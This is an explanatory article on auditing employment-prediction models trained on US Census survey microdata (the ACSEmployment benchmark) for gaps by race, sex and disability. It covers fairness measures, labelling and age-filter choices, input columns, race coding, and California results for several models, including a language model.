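# Auditing employment prediction from census data for gaps by race, sex and disability

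## The prediction task and the measures an audit uses

An audit of employment prediction checks whether a statistical model's predictions or errors differ by race, sex or disability. Researchers train the model on answers to a US census survey, then use it to predict whether other respondents have a job. For each group, they compare how often the model predicts a job and how often it is wrong. The method belongs to algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies such differences, and its usual benchmark for employment is ACSEmployment, published in 2021. The data don't include job applications or employers' decisions, so a gap on the benchmark is limited evidence about hiring.

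### The survey and its public file

The American Community Survey (ACS) is a survey of people and housing that the US Census Bureau runs year-round. It replaced the "long form", a detailed questionnaire that some households received with the ten-yearly census. The Bureau randomly selects about 3.5 million addresses each year, and the law requires residents to answer, according to its *Top Questions About the Survey*. A household has about a 1 in 480 chance of being selected in a given month, according to the Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing for federal approval of the survey. The Bureau also samples residents of group quarters, such as college dormitories, nursing homes, barracks and prisons.

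Most people use the ACS through finished tables, which give totals for a place, such as the number of workers in Pittsburgh who commute by bus. Training a model requires individual records, which come from the ACS Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS), a public file in which each row is one person and each column is one characteristic. The Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021), a handbook for data users, shows some rows from Pennsylvania. One row has 22 in the column for age, 2 in the column for sex and 02 in the column for means of transport to work, which together describe a 22-year-old woman who takes the bus or trolley to her job. Another row describes a 72-year-old woman, and its transport column is blank because the question applies only to workers.

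The full file has about 250 columns for each person. A one-year file holds roughly two-thirds of that year's responses, or about 1% of the population. Each record has a weight that reflects how many people it represents, and analysts need the weights for any national estimate. To protect confidentiality, the Bureau removes names and addresses, cuts off extreme values, swaps a small number of records with similar ones from neighboring areas, and identifies no area with fewer than about 100,000 people.

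The Bureau released the newest file, which covers 2024, in December 2025 (Census Bureau, *Updates*, 2025). The next one, for 2025, is late. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes the Bureau, issued an order on privacy methods. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, complained that the order bars "noise infusion", which means adding random error to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. In August the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date of the 2025 ACS estimates open while it looked for methods that comply. By October 13 it had set a date for the main tables but not for the PUMS file (Census State Data Centers, 2026). Files already public are exempt (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026), so researchers can still rerun audits on older years. Later files may differ. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist,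 counts every ACS table and PUMS file among the affected products, according to CTData's explainer *Differential Privacy*.

### From UCI Adult to ACSEmployment

Before 2021, most fairness research on data of this kind used UCI Adult, a set of 48,842 records from a 1994 Census Bureau survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used the dataset. They also traced its undocumented source and rebuilt it with each person's actual income, which let them vary the $50,000 threshold and see how the results changed.

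In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and the $50,000 cutoff lay at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Almost all Black people and women in the data fell below the cutoff, so a model could be accurate for them by nearly always predicting an income below it. A standard model was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, and an auditor who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that it served those groups best. Methods that equalize outcomes between groups also reduced accuracy much more with a cutoff near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Some of what the literature had reported about these methods therefore resulted from one arbitrary cutoff.

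Ding and colleagues released a replacement, a Python package called Folktables, which downloads PUMS files and turns them into prediction tasks. The first version had five tasks, on income, public health insurance, moving house, commuting time and employment. Each was available for every state and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers could train a model on data from one place or year and test it on data from another.

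The employment task, ACSEmployment, gives the model 17 inputs about a person: age, schooling, marital status, place in the household, sex, race, citizenship, birth in or outside the US, ancestry, military service, whether the person moved in the past year, the parents' employment status, whether the person is a grandparent living with grandchildren, a general disability indicator, and separate indicators for difficulty with hearing, vision and cognition. The task leaves out job-related columns because they can nearly reveal the answer. For example, a blank in the column for transport to work almost always means that the person is not employed.

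In this setting, "predict" means to guess a survey answer that already exists. Researchers train the model on most of the records, giving it both the inputs and the right answer, called the label. Training adjusts the model until its guesses fit the labels. The researchers then give it only the inputs for the records they held back, and compare its guesses with the labels. Typically the model produces a score between 0 and 1 for each person, and a cutoff, often 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no.

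The national version for 2018 has 3,236,107 records. Always guessing the more common answer is right 56.7% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each input, reached 74.3%. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, reached 78.5%. Ding and colleagues produced these modest baselines in 2021, using the software's default settings and at most 100,000 records from any state. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The results are a floor for comparison and don't show the best that current models can do.

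The boosted trees cut the error rate by about half, from 43.3% to 21.5%. It is unclear how much further a better model could reduce it. Ding and colleagues conjecture that well-tuned tree models already come close to the lowest error the inputs allow on these tasks. This is plausible, because people with identical answers on all 17 inputs can differ in whether they have a job. If they are right, stronger models and more computing power will not eliminate the errors, and it will still be necessary to ask which groups bear them.

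Auditors call a prediction of "employed" a selection, a term borrowed from hiring. On ACSEmployment the selection is hypothetical, because the label records employment status, not a hiring decision. A retired teacher and a job seeker rejected by ten firms are both labeled "not employed". The label also does not measure the quality of a job or a worker's fitness for it. In *Attachment I Question Wording for SOGI Test (English)*, the script of a Census Bureau field test, one hour of work in the past week is enough to answer yes to the question about work. A gap between groups on this benchmark describes a model and a survey, and cannot show that any employer discriminated. Ding and colleagues offer the data for comparing methods and warn against relying on them alone for research on inequality.

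### The measures, worked on 200 invented people

Suppose a model has made predictions for two groups of 100 people each. Every measure in an audit comes from four counts per group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, and predicted employed | 54 | 30 |
| Employed, but predicted not employed | 6 | 10 |
| Not employed, but predicted employed | 8 | 6 |
| Not employed, and predicted not employed | 32 | 54 |
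| Total | 100 | 100 |

The model is right for 86 people in group A and 84 in group B, so the two groups look much the same on accuracy alone. They differ more on the next five measures.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that is in fact employed | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model predicts to be employed | 62/100 = 62% | 36/100 = 36% |
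| True-positive rate | Share of employed people whom the model predicts to be employed | 54/60 = 90% | 30/40 = 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of people not employed whom the model predicts to be employed | 8/40 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of people predicted to be employed who are employed | 54/62 = 87.1% | 30/36 = 83.3% |

The true-positive and false-positive rates measure how often the model predicts employment for people who are employed and for people who are not, respectively. If a positive prediction brought some benefit, an employed member of group B would miss out 25% of the time, compared with 10% for an employed member of group A. Positive predictive value is the share of people predicted to be employed who actually are.

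Three further figures condense the comparison between groups:

- The demographic-parity gap is the highest group selection rate minus the lowest. Here it is 62 − 36 = 26 percentage points.
- The equalized-odds gap is the larger of two ranges, that of the true-positive rates and that of the false-positive rates. The ranges here are 90 − 75 = 15 points and 20 − 10 = 10 points, so the gap is 15 points.
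- The impact ratio is the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest: 36/62, or 0.58.

The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The invented model's ratio is well below that threshold. Two rates can look close when compared by their difference but far apart when compared by their ratio. For example, selection rates of 6% and 3% differ by only three points, but their ratio is 0.5.

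Papers also define the gap differently. The ACS race variable has nine categories, and a highest-minus-lowest gap compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates among those the auditor includes. Ding and colleagues instead report the selection rate for White people minus the rate for Black people, which can be negative. Gaps calculated in these two ways can't be compared directly.

The selection rate depends on the base rate as well as on the model's errors:

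selection rate = (true-positive rate × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For group B this gives 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.36, as in the table. A perfect model would have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups, and would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its equalized-odds gap would be zero, but its demographic-parity gap would still be 20 points and its impact ratio 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. A low impact ratio on a benchmark may therefore reflect a difference in employment that predates the model.

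An auditor also cannot expect the error measures to agree. If group B had group A's true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 20%, the model would select 36 of the 40 employed people in group B and 12 of the 60 who are not employed, 48 in all. The equalized-odds gap would close, but the positive predictive value for group B would drop from 83.3% to 75%, compared with 87.1% for group A. A positive prediction would then be much less reliable for group B than for group A. The impact ratio would improve to 0.77, still below the four-fifths threshold.

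A model is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same chance of employment in every group. When base rates differ between groups, only a perfect model can be calibrated in every group and also have equal error rates. Ding and colleagues cite this result to explain why larger datasets do not eliminate disparities. An auditor who reports a single measure has in effect chosen which kind of unfairness to look for, and should explain why.

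### Three uses of a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law, here mainly race, sex and disability. An audit can use the same column of the file in three ways, and arguments about whether to "use race" or "remove race" go wrong when people confuse these uses.

A model is aware of an attribute if it receives that attribute as an input when making predictions, and blind to it otherwise. The published form of ACSEmployment includes race, sex and disability among its 17 inputs, so a model trained on the full set is aware of all three.

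A protected attribute can also be an audit label, which the auditor uses to group people when checking results. The model doesn't need it as an input. In *Auditing Bias* (Chodrow, 2025), a course exercise on this task, students train a model on records from Michigan without race as an input, then use race to compare accuracy, positive predictive value and error rates between groups. The suggested inputs still include sex and disability, so the model is blind to race but not to the other two, and calling it "blind" is unclear without naming the attribute. If race had been missing from the file, the students could not have filled in a table like the one above. An organization that deletes the attribute everywhere therefore also loses the means of finding a gap.

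Finally, the attribute can be used to correct decisions. One simple method keeps the model unchanged but sets a different cutoff for each group, so that a score of 0.4 might be enough for a yes in group B while group A needs 0.5. Ding and colleagues tested cutoffs of this kind by race on their income task, along with methods that intervene before or during training. Such corrections can introduce errors. In the invented table, raising group B's selection rate to group A's 62% would mean selecting 62 people from a group in which only 40 are employed, so at least 22 of those predictions would be wrong. Whether those errors are unjust or acceptable depends on how the predictions are used, and predictions on a benchmark aren't used to decide anything.

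Two concepts in US law bear on these choices. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. An aware model, or a separate cutoff for each group, invites a complaint of disparate treatment, since two people who differ only in race may get different answers. Sorting results by race afterward, by contrast, changes nobody's prediction. A blind model does not use the attribute explicitly but remains open to a complaint of disparate impact, because its permitted inputs may include proxies that carry information about the attribute, as citizenship and place of birth can for race.

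## Setting up the audit: whom to count and which attributes to use

Before training a model, an auditor must decide what counts as employed, whose records to include and which columns to use as inputs. Folktables supplies a default for each decision. The defaults are convenient and make studies easier to compare, but they affect the size of the gaps an audit finds. The package also seems to differ in two places from the 2021 paper that introduced it.

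### What counts as employed

The label comes from a PUMS column named ESR, short for employment status recode. Ding and colleagues set the label to 1 if ESR equals 1 and to 0 otherwise. The Census Bureau defines the codes, and the table's last column shows the label assigned to each.

| ESR code | Meaning | Label in ACSEmployment |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Under 16 years old | Not employed |
| 1 | Civilian employed, at work | Employed |
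| 2 | Civilian employed, with a job but not at work | Not employed |
| 3 | Unemployed | Not employed |
| 4 | Armed forces, at work | Not employed |
| 5 | Armed forces, with a job but not at work | Not employed |
| 6 | Not in the labor force | Not employed |

Code 1 covers only civilians who worked in the week before they answered. The World Bank's catalog entry *2015 American Community Survey* (2025) gives that year's question as "Last week, did this person work for pay at a job (or business)?" Someone who did not work that week but has a job to go back to gets code 2. A nurse on maternity leave and a bus driver recovering from an operation therefore count as not employed on this benchmark, although official statistics would count them as employed.

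Maternity leave lowers the measured employment of women, and medical leave probably lowers that of people with disabilities. The label can also make sensible predictions count as errors. Suppose that 1,000 women include 600 at work, 20 on leave from a job and 380 without one, and that a model predicts employment for 18 of the 20 and 80 of the 380. Under the default label, which counts women on leave as not employed, the 18 predictions are errors and the false-positive rate is 98/400, or 24.5%. If the auditor counted women on leave as employed, the same predictions would give a rate of 80/380, or 21.1%.

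Members of the armed forces have code 4 or 5, so the task labels all of them not employed. The inputs include a military service column, MIL, in which code 1 means "now on active duty". A model can learn from this column to predict "not employed" for nearly everyone on active duty, and the benchmark will score those predictions as correct. Most people on active duty are men, and many are young, so the label lowers the share of young men counted as employed, especially in places with large military bases. People on leave and people in the military are few in national data, so they are unlikely to account for a large gap, but they could matter for a gap of one or two percentage points or in a small group.

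Descriptions of the task tend to omit that the target counts only civilians who are at work. *Auditing Bias* describes ESR to students as 1 for employed people and 0 for others. Cruz's *Dataset Card for folktexts*, which documents a version of the same tasks for language models, comes closer with "an employed civilian", but that also describes a civilian on leave.

An auditor can change the label with one line of code. Counting codes 1, 2, 4 and 5 as employed matches the everyday meaning of having a job, while removing the armed forces from the data and counting codes 1 and 2 measures civilian employment. Either change makes the results harder to compare with published ones, so the auditor should also report results for the default label.

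The label 0 is just as broad, since it combines job seekers with everyone outside the labor force. According to Census Reporter's *Employment*, a guide to the survey's tables, the Bureau's official tables first divide people aged 16 and over into those in the labor force and those outside it. An auditor interested in job seekers could do the same by keeping only ESR codes 1 to 5. Without that filter, a gap between two groups in ACSEmployment can come from differences in age, study or caring for relatives as easily as from differences in unemployment.

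### Whose records are in the data

Ding and colleagues describe ACSEmployment as covering people between 16 and 90. Their appendix gives the rule as older than 16 and younger than 90, which excludes 16-year-olds. Later papers repeat the range, including *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). However, the record counts don't match this range, and the dataset distributed as ACSEmployment appears to contain everyone in the survey file, from newborns up.

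The national dataset for 2018 appears not to have been filtered by age. It has 3,236,107 records, while the entire US person file for that year, children included, has 3,214,539. The second figure is the sum of the counts on IPUMS's *US2018A_NWAV*, a page about one column of the file in the University of Minnesota's archive of census data. Folktables also covers Puerto Rico, which probably explains why its total is slightly higher. An age filter would have removed several hundred thousand people, leaving the total well below that of the full file.

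California's figures also suggest that the dataset includes people of all ages. *ACSEmployment* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a catalog record of the dataset, lists 378,817 people for the state in 2018. California had 39.5 million residents in mid-2019, according to IndexMundi's *California Facts*, so the dataset holds 0.96% of its population, about the share that the public file contains for all ages. With the age filter, the share would be closer to 0.8%.

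The code in *Auditing Bias* shows how children can end up in the data. Folktables lets users supply a filtering function when they define a task, and the course supplies one that returns the data unchanged, so all 99,419 Michigan records are kept. The code labels a child as not employed because the child's ESR is blank rather than 1. The course wrote its own task definition, so its code alone doesn't establish how the packaged task behaves, but the national and Californian counts suggest that the packaged task includes children too.

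The filter changes the base rate substantially. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, reports that 1,472,722 of all 3,236,107 records (45.5%) are labeled employed. *LLM-Select* (2024), a study of how well language models choose inputs for other models, applied the filter to California and got a sample with 57.0% employed. Both figures are shares of records, not population estimates, because Folktables ignores the survey weights, as *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) points out.

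The difference also affects how to interpret the baseline accuracies from 2021. Across all the records, always guessing the more common answer, "not employed", is right 54.5% of the time, but Ding and colleagues report 56.7%. Their cap of 100,000 records per state seems unlikely to explain the two-point gap. Their figure is much closer to the 57.0% in *LLM-Select*, where the more common answer is "employed". Ding and colleagues most likely applied the filter when they measured accuracy but not when they counted records. If so, the 78.5% accuracy of their boosted trees is for adults only and isn't directly comparable with results on the unfiltered data.

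Children make the task easier, because a model can predict from little more than the age column that a six-year-old has no job. The employment shares suggest that the filter removes about a fifth of the records. If a model is right for 78.5% of adults and for every child, its accuracy on everyone is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.785, or 82.8%. Including children lowers its error rate from 21.5% to 17.2%, although the model is no better for any adult. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) used Californian data from 2022 and selected tasks on which a baseline reached at least 80% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for employed people and the accuracy for everyone else. Including children would make that threshold easier to reach, though a stronger model might reach it without them.

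When children are included, the effect on comparisons between groups matters more for an audit than the effect on accuracy. Suppose the 200 invented people from the previous section are all adults, we add 25 children to group A and 45 to group B, and the model correctly predicts that none of the 70 children has a job.

| Measure | A, adults only | A, with children | B, adults only | B, with children |
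|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 88.8% | 84% | 89.0% |
| Base rate | 60% | 48.0% | 40% | 27.6% |
| Selection rate | 62% | 49.6% | 36% | 24.8% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 12.3% | 10% | 5.7% |

The impact ratio drops from 0.58 to 0.50 only because group B has more children. It would have stayed at 0.58 if both groups had gained children in the same proportion. The difference in false-positive rates shrinks from 10 points to 6.6, which makes the model look fairer, and the model becomes more accurate for group B than for group A. The true-positive rates stay the same because no child is employed, and positive predictive value would also stay the same because the model selects none of the children. Real groups do differ in age. The US multiracial population, for example, is much younger than the White population.

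The upper age limit can change the measured gaps too. The unemployment task in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which also uses the ACS, includes only people over 18 and under 62, the age at which Americans become eligible for Social Security income. A limit of 90 includes most retirees. White Americans are older on average than other Americans, so including retirees lowers the White employment rate more and can make a racial gap among working-age people look smaller.

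People in prisons and nursing homes raise a similar problem. The survey samples them, and the relationship column, RELP, has a separate code for them. The first five Michigan records that *Auditing Bias* prints all belong to people in group quarters, two of them in institutions, and none of the five is in the labor force. If an audit includes people in institutions, the measured gaps will partly reflect racial differences in imprisonment and the disabilities of nursing-home residents. Including them may be right for a study of who has work in the whole population, but an audit meant to represent the job market has good reason to leave them out.

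None of these choices is wrong, but results from different populations are not comparable. Readers can work out which version a paper used if it states its age range, number of records and share employed, but not if it states only "we use ACSEmployment".

### Which columns the model receives

The 2021 paper lists 17 inputs, but the package appears to supply 16. *US Census Employment dataset*, a tutorial from the model-monitoring software maker NannyML, prints the package's column names. The missing one is GCL, the column on grandparents living with grandchildren. Corrada-Emmanuel also counts 16, as do Ganesh and colleagues. The table gives the paper's full list, with the 2018 codes and each column's role in an audit.

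| Column | What it records | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| RAC1P | Race, in nine codes | Protected |
| SEX | Male or female | Protected |
| DIS | With or without a disability | Protected |
| DEAR, DEYE, DREM | Difficulty with hearing, vision and cognition | Protected |
| AGEP | Age in years | Protected from 40 up in federal employment law |
| MAR | Marital status, in five codes | Close: some states protect it |
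| CIT | Citizenship, and how the person acquired it | Close: related to national origin |
| NATIVITY | Native or foreign-born | Close: related to national origin |
| ANC | Whether the person reported one ancestry or several | Close in subject, but does not record which ancestry |
| MIL | Military service | Close: federal law protects service members |
| RELP | Place in the household, or residence in group quarters | Possible proxy |
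| ESP | Which parents the person lives with, and whether they are in the labor force | Possible proxy |
| SCHL | Schooling, in 24 levels | Possible proxy |
| MIG | Whether the person lived in the same home a year ago | Possible proxy |
| GCL | Grandparent living with grandchildren | Possible proxy; in the paper but not the package |

More than half of these columns record a protected attribute or something close to one. Without them, a model would rely mainly on schooling and household arrangements.

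The columns also overlap, so deleting one may remove very little information. CIT codes 1 to 3 cover people born in the US or its territories or to American parents abroad, and codes 4 and 5 cover naturalized citizens and noncitizens, so CIT already determines NATIVITY. DIS summarizes the survey's disability questions, including the three on hearing, vision and cognition. Many disabled people can still be identified from those three columns without DIS, so an auditor who wants to keep disability out of the model has to remove at least all four. RELP has a code for "husband/wife", so it still shows some people's marital status after MAR is removed.

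The first record in NannyML's printout, from Massachusetts in 2014, gives a model 16 numbers as inputs, including 30 for age and 19 for some college but no degree. They describe a married Black man who is the reference person of his household, has no disability, was born in the US, moved to a different home in the past year and never served in the military. The sixth number, for his parents' employment, is 0, which is not one of the survey's codes for that column. The survey leaves the column blank for most adults who do not live with their parents, and the package has evidently filled the blank with a zero.

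In data without an age filter, a model can use these zeros to identify children even if the age column is removed, because MIL is blank for everyone under 17 and for no one else.

The codes for race, marital status and household position are category labels, so their order is meaningless. A logistic regression that receives RAC1P as a single number fits one straight-line effect across all nine codes, as if code 9 were further from code 1 than code 2 is. It therefore cannot give Asian people (code 6) and Native Hawaiians (code 7) effects of opposite sign. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which replaces the column with a separate yes-or-no column for each category, as *LLM-Select* does. Decision trees are less affected because they can split the codes at several points. Two models described as "aware of race" can therefore differ greatly in how fully they use it.

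Researchers differ on which protected columns to pass to the model. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a benchmark for comparing methods of reducing bias, lets the user decide. It always keeps the protected attributes available for measuring gaps, and a setting determines whether the model receives them too. The next table compares this approach with the package's default and with the Middlebury College course behind *Auditing Bias*.

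| | Folktables default | *Auditing Bias* | ABCFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | Yes | No | Depends on the setting |
| Sex as an input | Yes | Yes | Depends on the setting |
| Disability as an input | Yes | Yes | Depends on the setting |
| Age and marital status as inputs | Yes | Yes | Depends on the setting |
| Number of inputs | 16 | 15 | 34 after preprocessing |
| Audit labels | The auditor's choice | Race in the worked example | Sex, age, marital status, race and disability |

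The default attributes suit a comparison with earlier results, but they include race, which would be legally risky to use in a hiring tool. The course leaves out the race column, so its setup is closer to what an organization might build if it worried only about race. Its students can still measure a racial gap in the model's predictions, but they cannot attribute that gap to proxies unless they also train a model with race and compare the two.

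ABCFair makes that comparison easy, but its list of protected attributes for this task includes age and marital status, and age is a strong predictor of employment. If a user withholds the whole list and accuracy falls, the loss of age may be the main cause, so the result is little evidence about race. Corrada-Emmanuel likewise held out age, sex and race together and kept 13 columns, including all four on disability. The accuracies of about 65% in that study do not show how much the removal reduced accuracy, because each of the four small neural networks received only three columns. Corrada-Emmanuel wanted the networks to make independent errors, not to reach the highest accuracy. A cleaner experiment removes one attribute at a time, along with the columns that restate it, and keeps the model and the records the same.

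Audits of newer data also have to deal with a changed column. The Census Bureau's *2018 ACS PUMS Data Dictionary* (2019) defines the columns for 2018 only. From 2019, RELSHIPP replaces RELP, with different code numbers and separate categories for same-sex and opposite-sex spouses and partners. The 2018 definition of the task fails on these files until the user replaces RELP, and using RELSHIPP gives the model information about sexual orientation, which federal employment law also covers. ABCFair drops the relationship column. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, which uses data up to 2022 from the ten most populous states, includes its own list of inputs, which is sensible for any audit that uses data from after 2018.

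### How the file codes race and sex

RAC1P sorts everyone into one of nine categories:

| Code | Race reported |
|---|---|
| 1 | White only |
| 2 | Black or African American only |
| 3 | American Indian only |
| 4 | Alaska Native only |
| 5 | Named American Indian and Alaska Native tribes, or either of these groups without further detail |
| 6 | Asian only |
| 7 | Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander only |
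| 8 | Any other single race |
| 9 | More than one race |

The Bureau's labels use "alone" for people who reported only one race, as in "White alone". Three of the nine codes divide the small American Indian and Alaska Native population, while a single code covers all Asian Americans, whose employment varies a good deal by country of origin. If an auditor subtracts the lowest rate from the highest across all nine codes, one of those two rates will often come from one of the smallest groups, where a few dozen people can determine the result. *Auditing Bias* warns students not to audit for racial bias in Vermont because the state's sample has too few Black people.

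Most audits therefore merge race codes or leave some out, as Ding and colleagues do when they compare only White and Black people. *Auditing Bias* describes code 3 and above as "other self-identified racial groups". *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* reports a sample that is 62% White, 17% Asian and 5% Black, and puts the remaining 16%, about three times the size of the Black group, under "other minorities". ABCFair merges the small groups and can reduce race to two categories, one advantaged and one disadvantaged.

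Merging groups makes the rates steadier but can hide the people an audit is meant to find. If a model selects 60% of 900 people in one group and 40% of 100 people in another, the merged group has a selection rate of 58%, which barely reflects the smaller group's disadvantage. Defrance and colleagues make the same objection to the two-category format, in which bias against some members of the disadvantaged group will look smaller than it is if the rest of the group fares better. A merged table is easier to trust if the auditor also reports the size and rates of each original group large enough to measure.

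Hispanic origin is absent from the inputs and from RAC1P. The survey asks about it in a separate question, and a Hispanic person can have any of the nine race codes. "White alone" and "some other race alone" therefore both include many Hispanic people, and an audit by RAC1P cannot measure gaps for Hispanic people as a group, though they are the largest ethnic minority in the US. Official employment tables report Hispanic origin, and the full PUMS file records it in the HISP column. Folktables takes the group column separately from the inputs, so an auditor can use HISP to define groups without giving it to the model. *Auditing Bias* already handles race this way.

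In 2020 the Census Bureau changed how it asks about race and how it codes the answers, and the share of people in the multiracial category rose sharply. The codes 1 to 9 still stand for the same categories, but people with the same background may have different codes in 2018 and 2022. A change in a group's selection rate between those years may therefore partly reflect a change in who is counted in it.

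SEX has two codes, 1 for male and 2 for female. Ganesh and colleagues call the attribute "perceived gender", which is misleading because the value is an answer on a survey form, often given by another member of the household. The file has no column for gender identity, so an audit can compare men with women but cannot check how a model treats transgender or nonbinary people.

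## Measuring and explaining gaps by race and sex

After choosing the label, records and inputs, an auditor can measure a gap with a few lines of code, but explaining it is harder. Standard models trained on Californian records fail the four-fifths rule by race and pass it by sex. A model that made no mistakes would do the same, because actual employment rates differ between the groups. The auditor therefore has to work out how much of a gap comes from the population and how much from the model.

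### Results for California

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether the precision of a computer's arithmetic can change the outcome of a fairness audit. As a baseline, they audited several models at high precision on tasks that included ACSEmployment for California in 2018. The models receive race and sex as inputs, and Zhang and Chu merged the nine race codes into six groups. The test set has 75,763 people, a fifth of all 378,817 records for the state, so it includes children.

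| Group | People in the test set | Employed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 46,501 | 21,323 | 45.9% |
| Asian | 11,926 | 5,869 | 49.2% |
| Some other race | 8,821 | 4,028 | 45.7% |
| Two or more races | 3,772 | 1,336 | 35.4% |
| Black | 3,771 | 1,445 | 38.3% |
| American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 972 | 414 | 42.6% |
| Men | 37,316 | 18,181 | 48.7% |
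| Women | 38,447 | 16,234 | 42.2% |

The next table gives the gaps for three models trained on the task and for Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters that had no training on these data. For 20,000 of the test records, the language model received the person's answers in a prompt and predicted whether the person was employed. The ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals, showing how much a result might vary with a different draw of records. The last row of each half gives the scores of a perfect predictor on the full test set.

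| Model | Demographic-parity gap, in points | Equalized-odds gap, in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By race** | | | |
| Logistic regression | 16.7 (15.4–18.7) | 13.9 (12.0–15.8) | 0.72 (0.69–0.74) |
| Neural network | 14.8 (13.3–16.6) | 9.1 (7.5–11.1) | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) |
| Boosted trees | 15.6 (14.0–17.5) | 9.7 (8.0–11.5) | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) |
| Language model | 33.0 (30.6–35.1) | 40.7 (37.1–43.9) | 0.42 (0.39–0.46) |
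| Perfect predictor | 13.8 | 0 | 0.72 |
| **By sex** | | | |
| Logistic regression | 8.8 (8.1–9.5) | 11.5 (10.8–12.3) | Above 0.8 |
| Neural network | 3.9 (3.2–4.6) | 6.2 (5.6–7.0) | 0.92 (0.91–0.94) |
| Boosted trees | 4.7 (3.9–5.3) | 6.6 (5.9–7.4) | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Language model | 5.7 (4.3–7.0) | 5.2 (3.3–7.0) | 0.88 (0.86–0.91) |
| Perfect predictor | 6.5 | 0 | 0.87 |

All four models pass the four-fifths rule by sex but fail it by race, where even the upper ends of their intervals lie below 0.8. Zhang and Chu also apply a five-point tolerance to the gaps in selection rates and error rates, which they describe as a diagnostic criterion and not a standard of fairness. No model in the table meets it by race. By sex, the neural network and the boosted trees meet it for selection rates only, and logistic regression and the language model meet it for neither.

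The trained models differ from one another more in their gaps by sex than in their gaps by race. Logistic regression has a selection gap of 8.8 points between men and women, over twice the neural network's 3.9. Both were tested on the same records, so the population can't explain the difference between their gaps. A likely reason is that logistic regression adds one fixed contribution for sex, whatever the person's age or household. Sex matters little to whether a single 22-year-old works and more to whether a married 35-year-old does, and a neural network or a set of trees can learn this pattern.

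The language model has by far the largest gaps by race, but its gaps by sex are similar to those of the other models. A single verdict of "biased" or "not biased" would therefore be wrong about either race or sex. In its sample of 20,000 records, a perfect predictor would have an impact ratio of 0.75 by race, so base rates alone cannot explain the model's 0.42. Its true- or false-positive rates also differ by up to 41 points between racial groups. By sex, the model selects 41.9% of women and 47.6% of men, and it correctly identifies 64.3% of employed women and 69.4% of employed men. Its false-positive rates are 25.3% for women and 27.2% for men.

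Zhang and Chu also tested a smaller language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which at its original cutoff predicted employment for only 0.094% of people, about 71 in the whole test set. Because it selected almost no one in any group, its selection rates by sex differed by only 0.13 points and its equalized-odds gap was only 0.23 points, so it easily passed both gap tests. But its impact ratio was 0.20 by sex, and zero by race because it selected no one from at least one racial group. When Zhang and Chu lowered the cutoff so that the model selected 45.6% of people, its equalized-odds gap by sex rose to 7.4 points. A table of gaps should therefore always include the overall selection rate, since a gap can be small just because the model selects hardly anyone.

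### Other states and other years

California's results may not hold elsewhere because few other states share its racial mix. About 16% of its test records belong to Asian people and 5% to Black people. In 2021, Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on one state's records, tested them on that state and the other 49, and measured the difference in selection rates between White and Black people.

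Moving an employment model to another state, like moving an income model, had unpredictable effects. Both accuracy and the racial gap could rise or fall. Even a model adjusted to select White and Black people at equal rates in its home state could select them at unequal rates in another. This makes sense because states differ in the makeup of their populations and in how people's answers relate to their chance of having a job. An audit in Michigan is therefore weak evidence about the same model's gap in Texas.

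Ding and colleagues report that a single national model for predicting income had a gap of 17.7 points between White and Black people and an accuracy of 81.7%. Separate models for each state, with their results pooled, had a gap of 16.9 points and an accuracy of 82.8%. Methods for reducing the gap also varied in their effect, and one cut it by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others.

Gaps changed much less over time than between states. The same researchers trained a national model on data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. On most of their tasks, which included employment, accuracy declined somewhat while the racial gap in selection rates stayed almost constant. They leave open why time matters less than place. One plausible reason is that the country changes little in four years, whereas Vermont and Mississippi differ greatly in age, race and industry. There was also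 no recession in those years, so the result may not hold for a year like 2020, when the pandemic put millions of people out of work within weeks.

### What the base rates explain

A perfect predictor selects each group at its base rate, the share of the group that is employed. In the California test set, it would select 42.2% of women and 48.7% of men, an impact ratio of 0.87. By race, its selection rates would range from 35.4% for people of two or more races to 49.2% for Asian people. That ratio is 0.72, so the perfect predictor would fail the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8.

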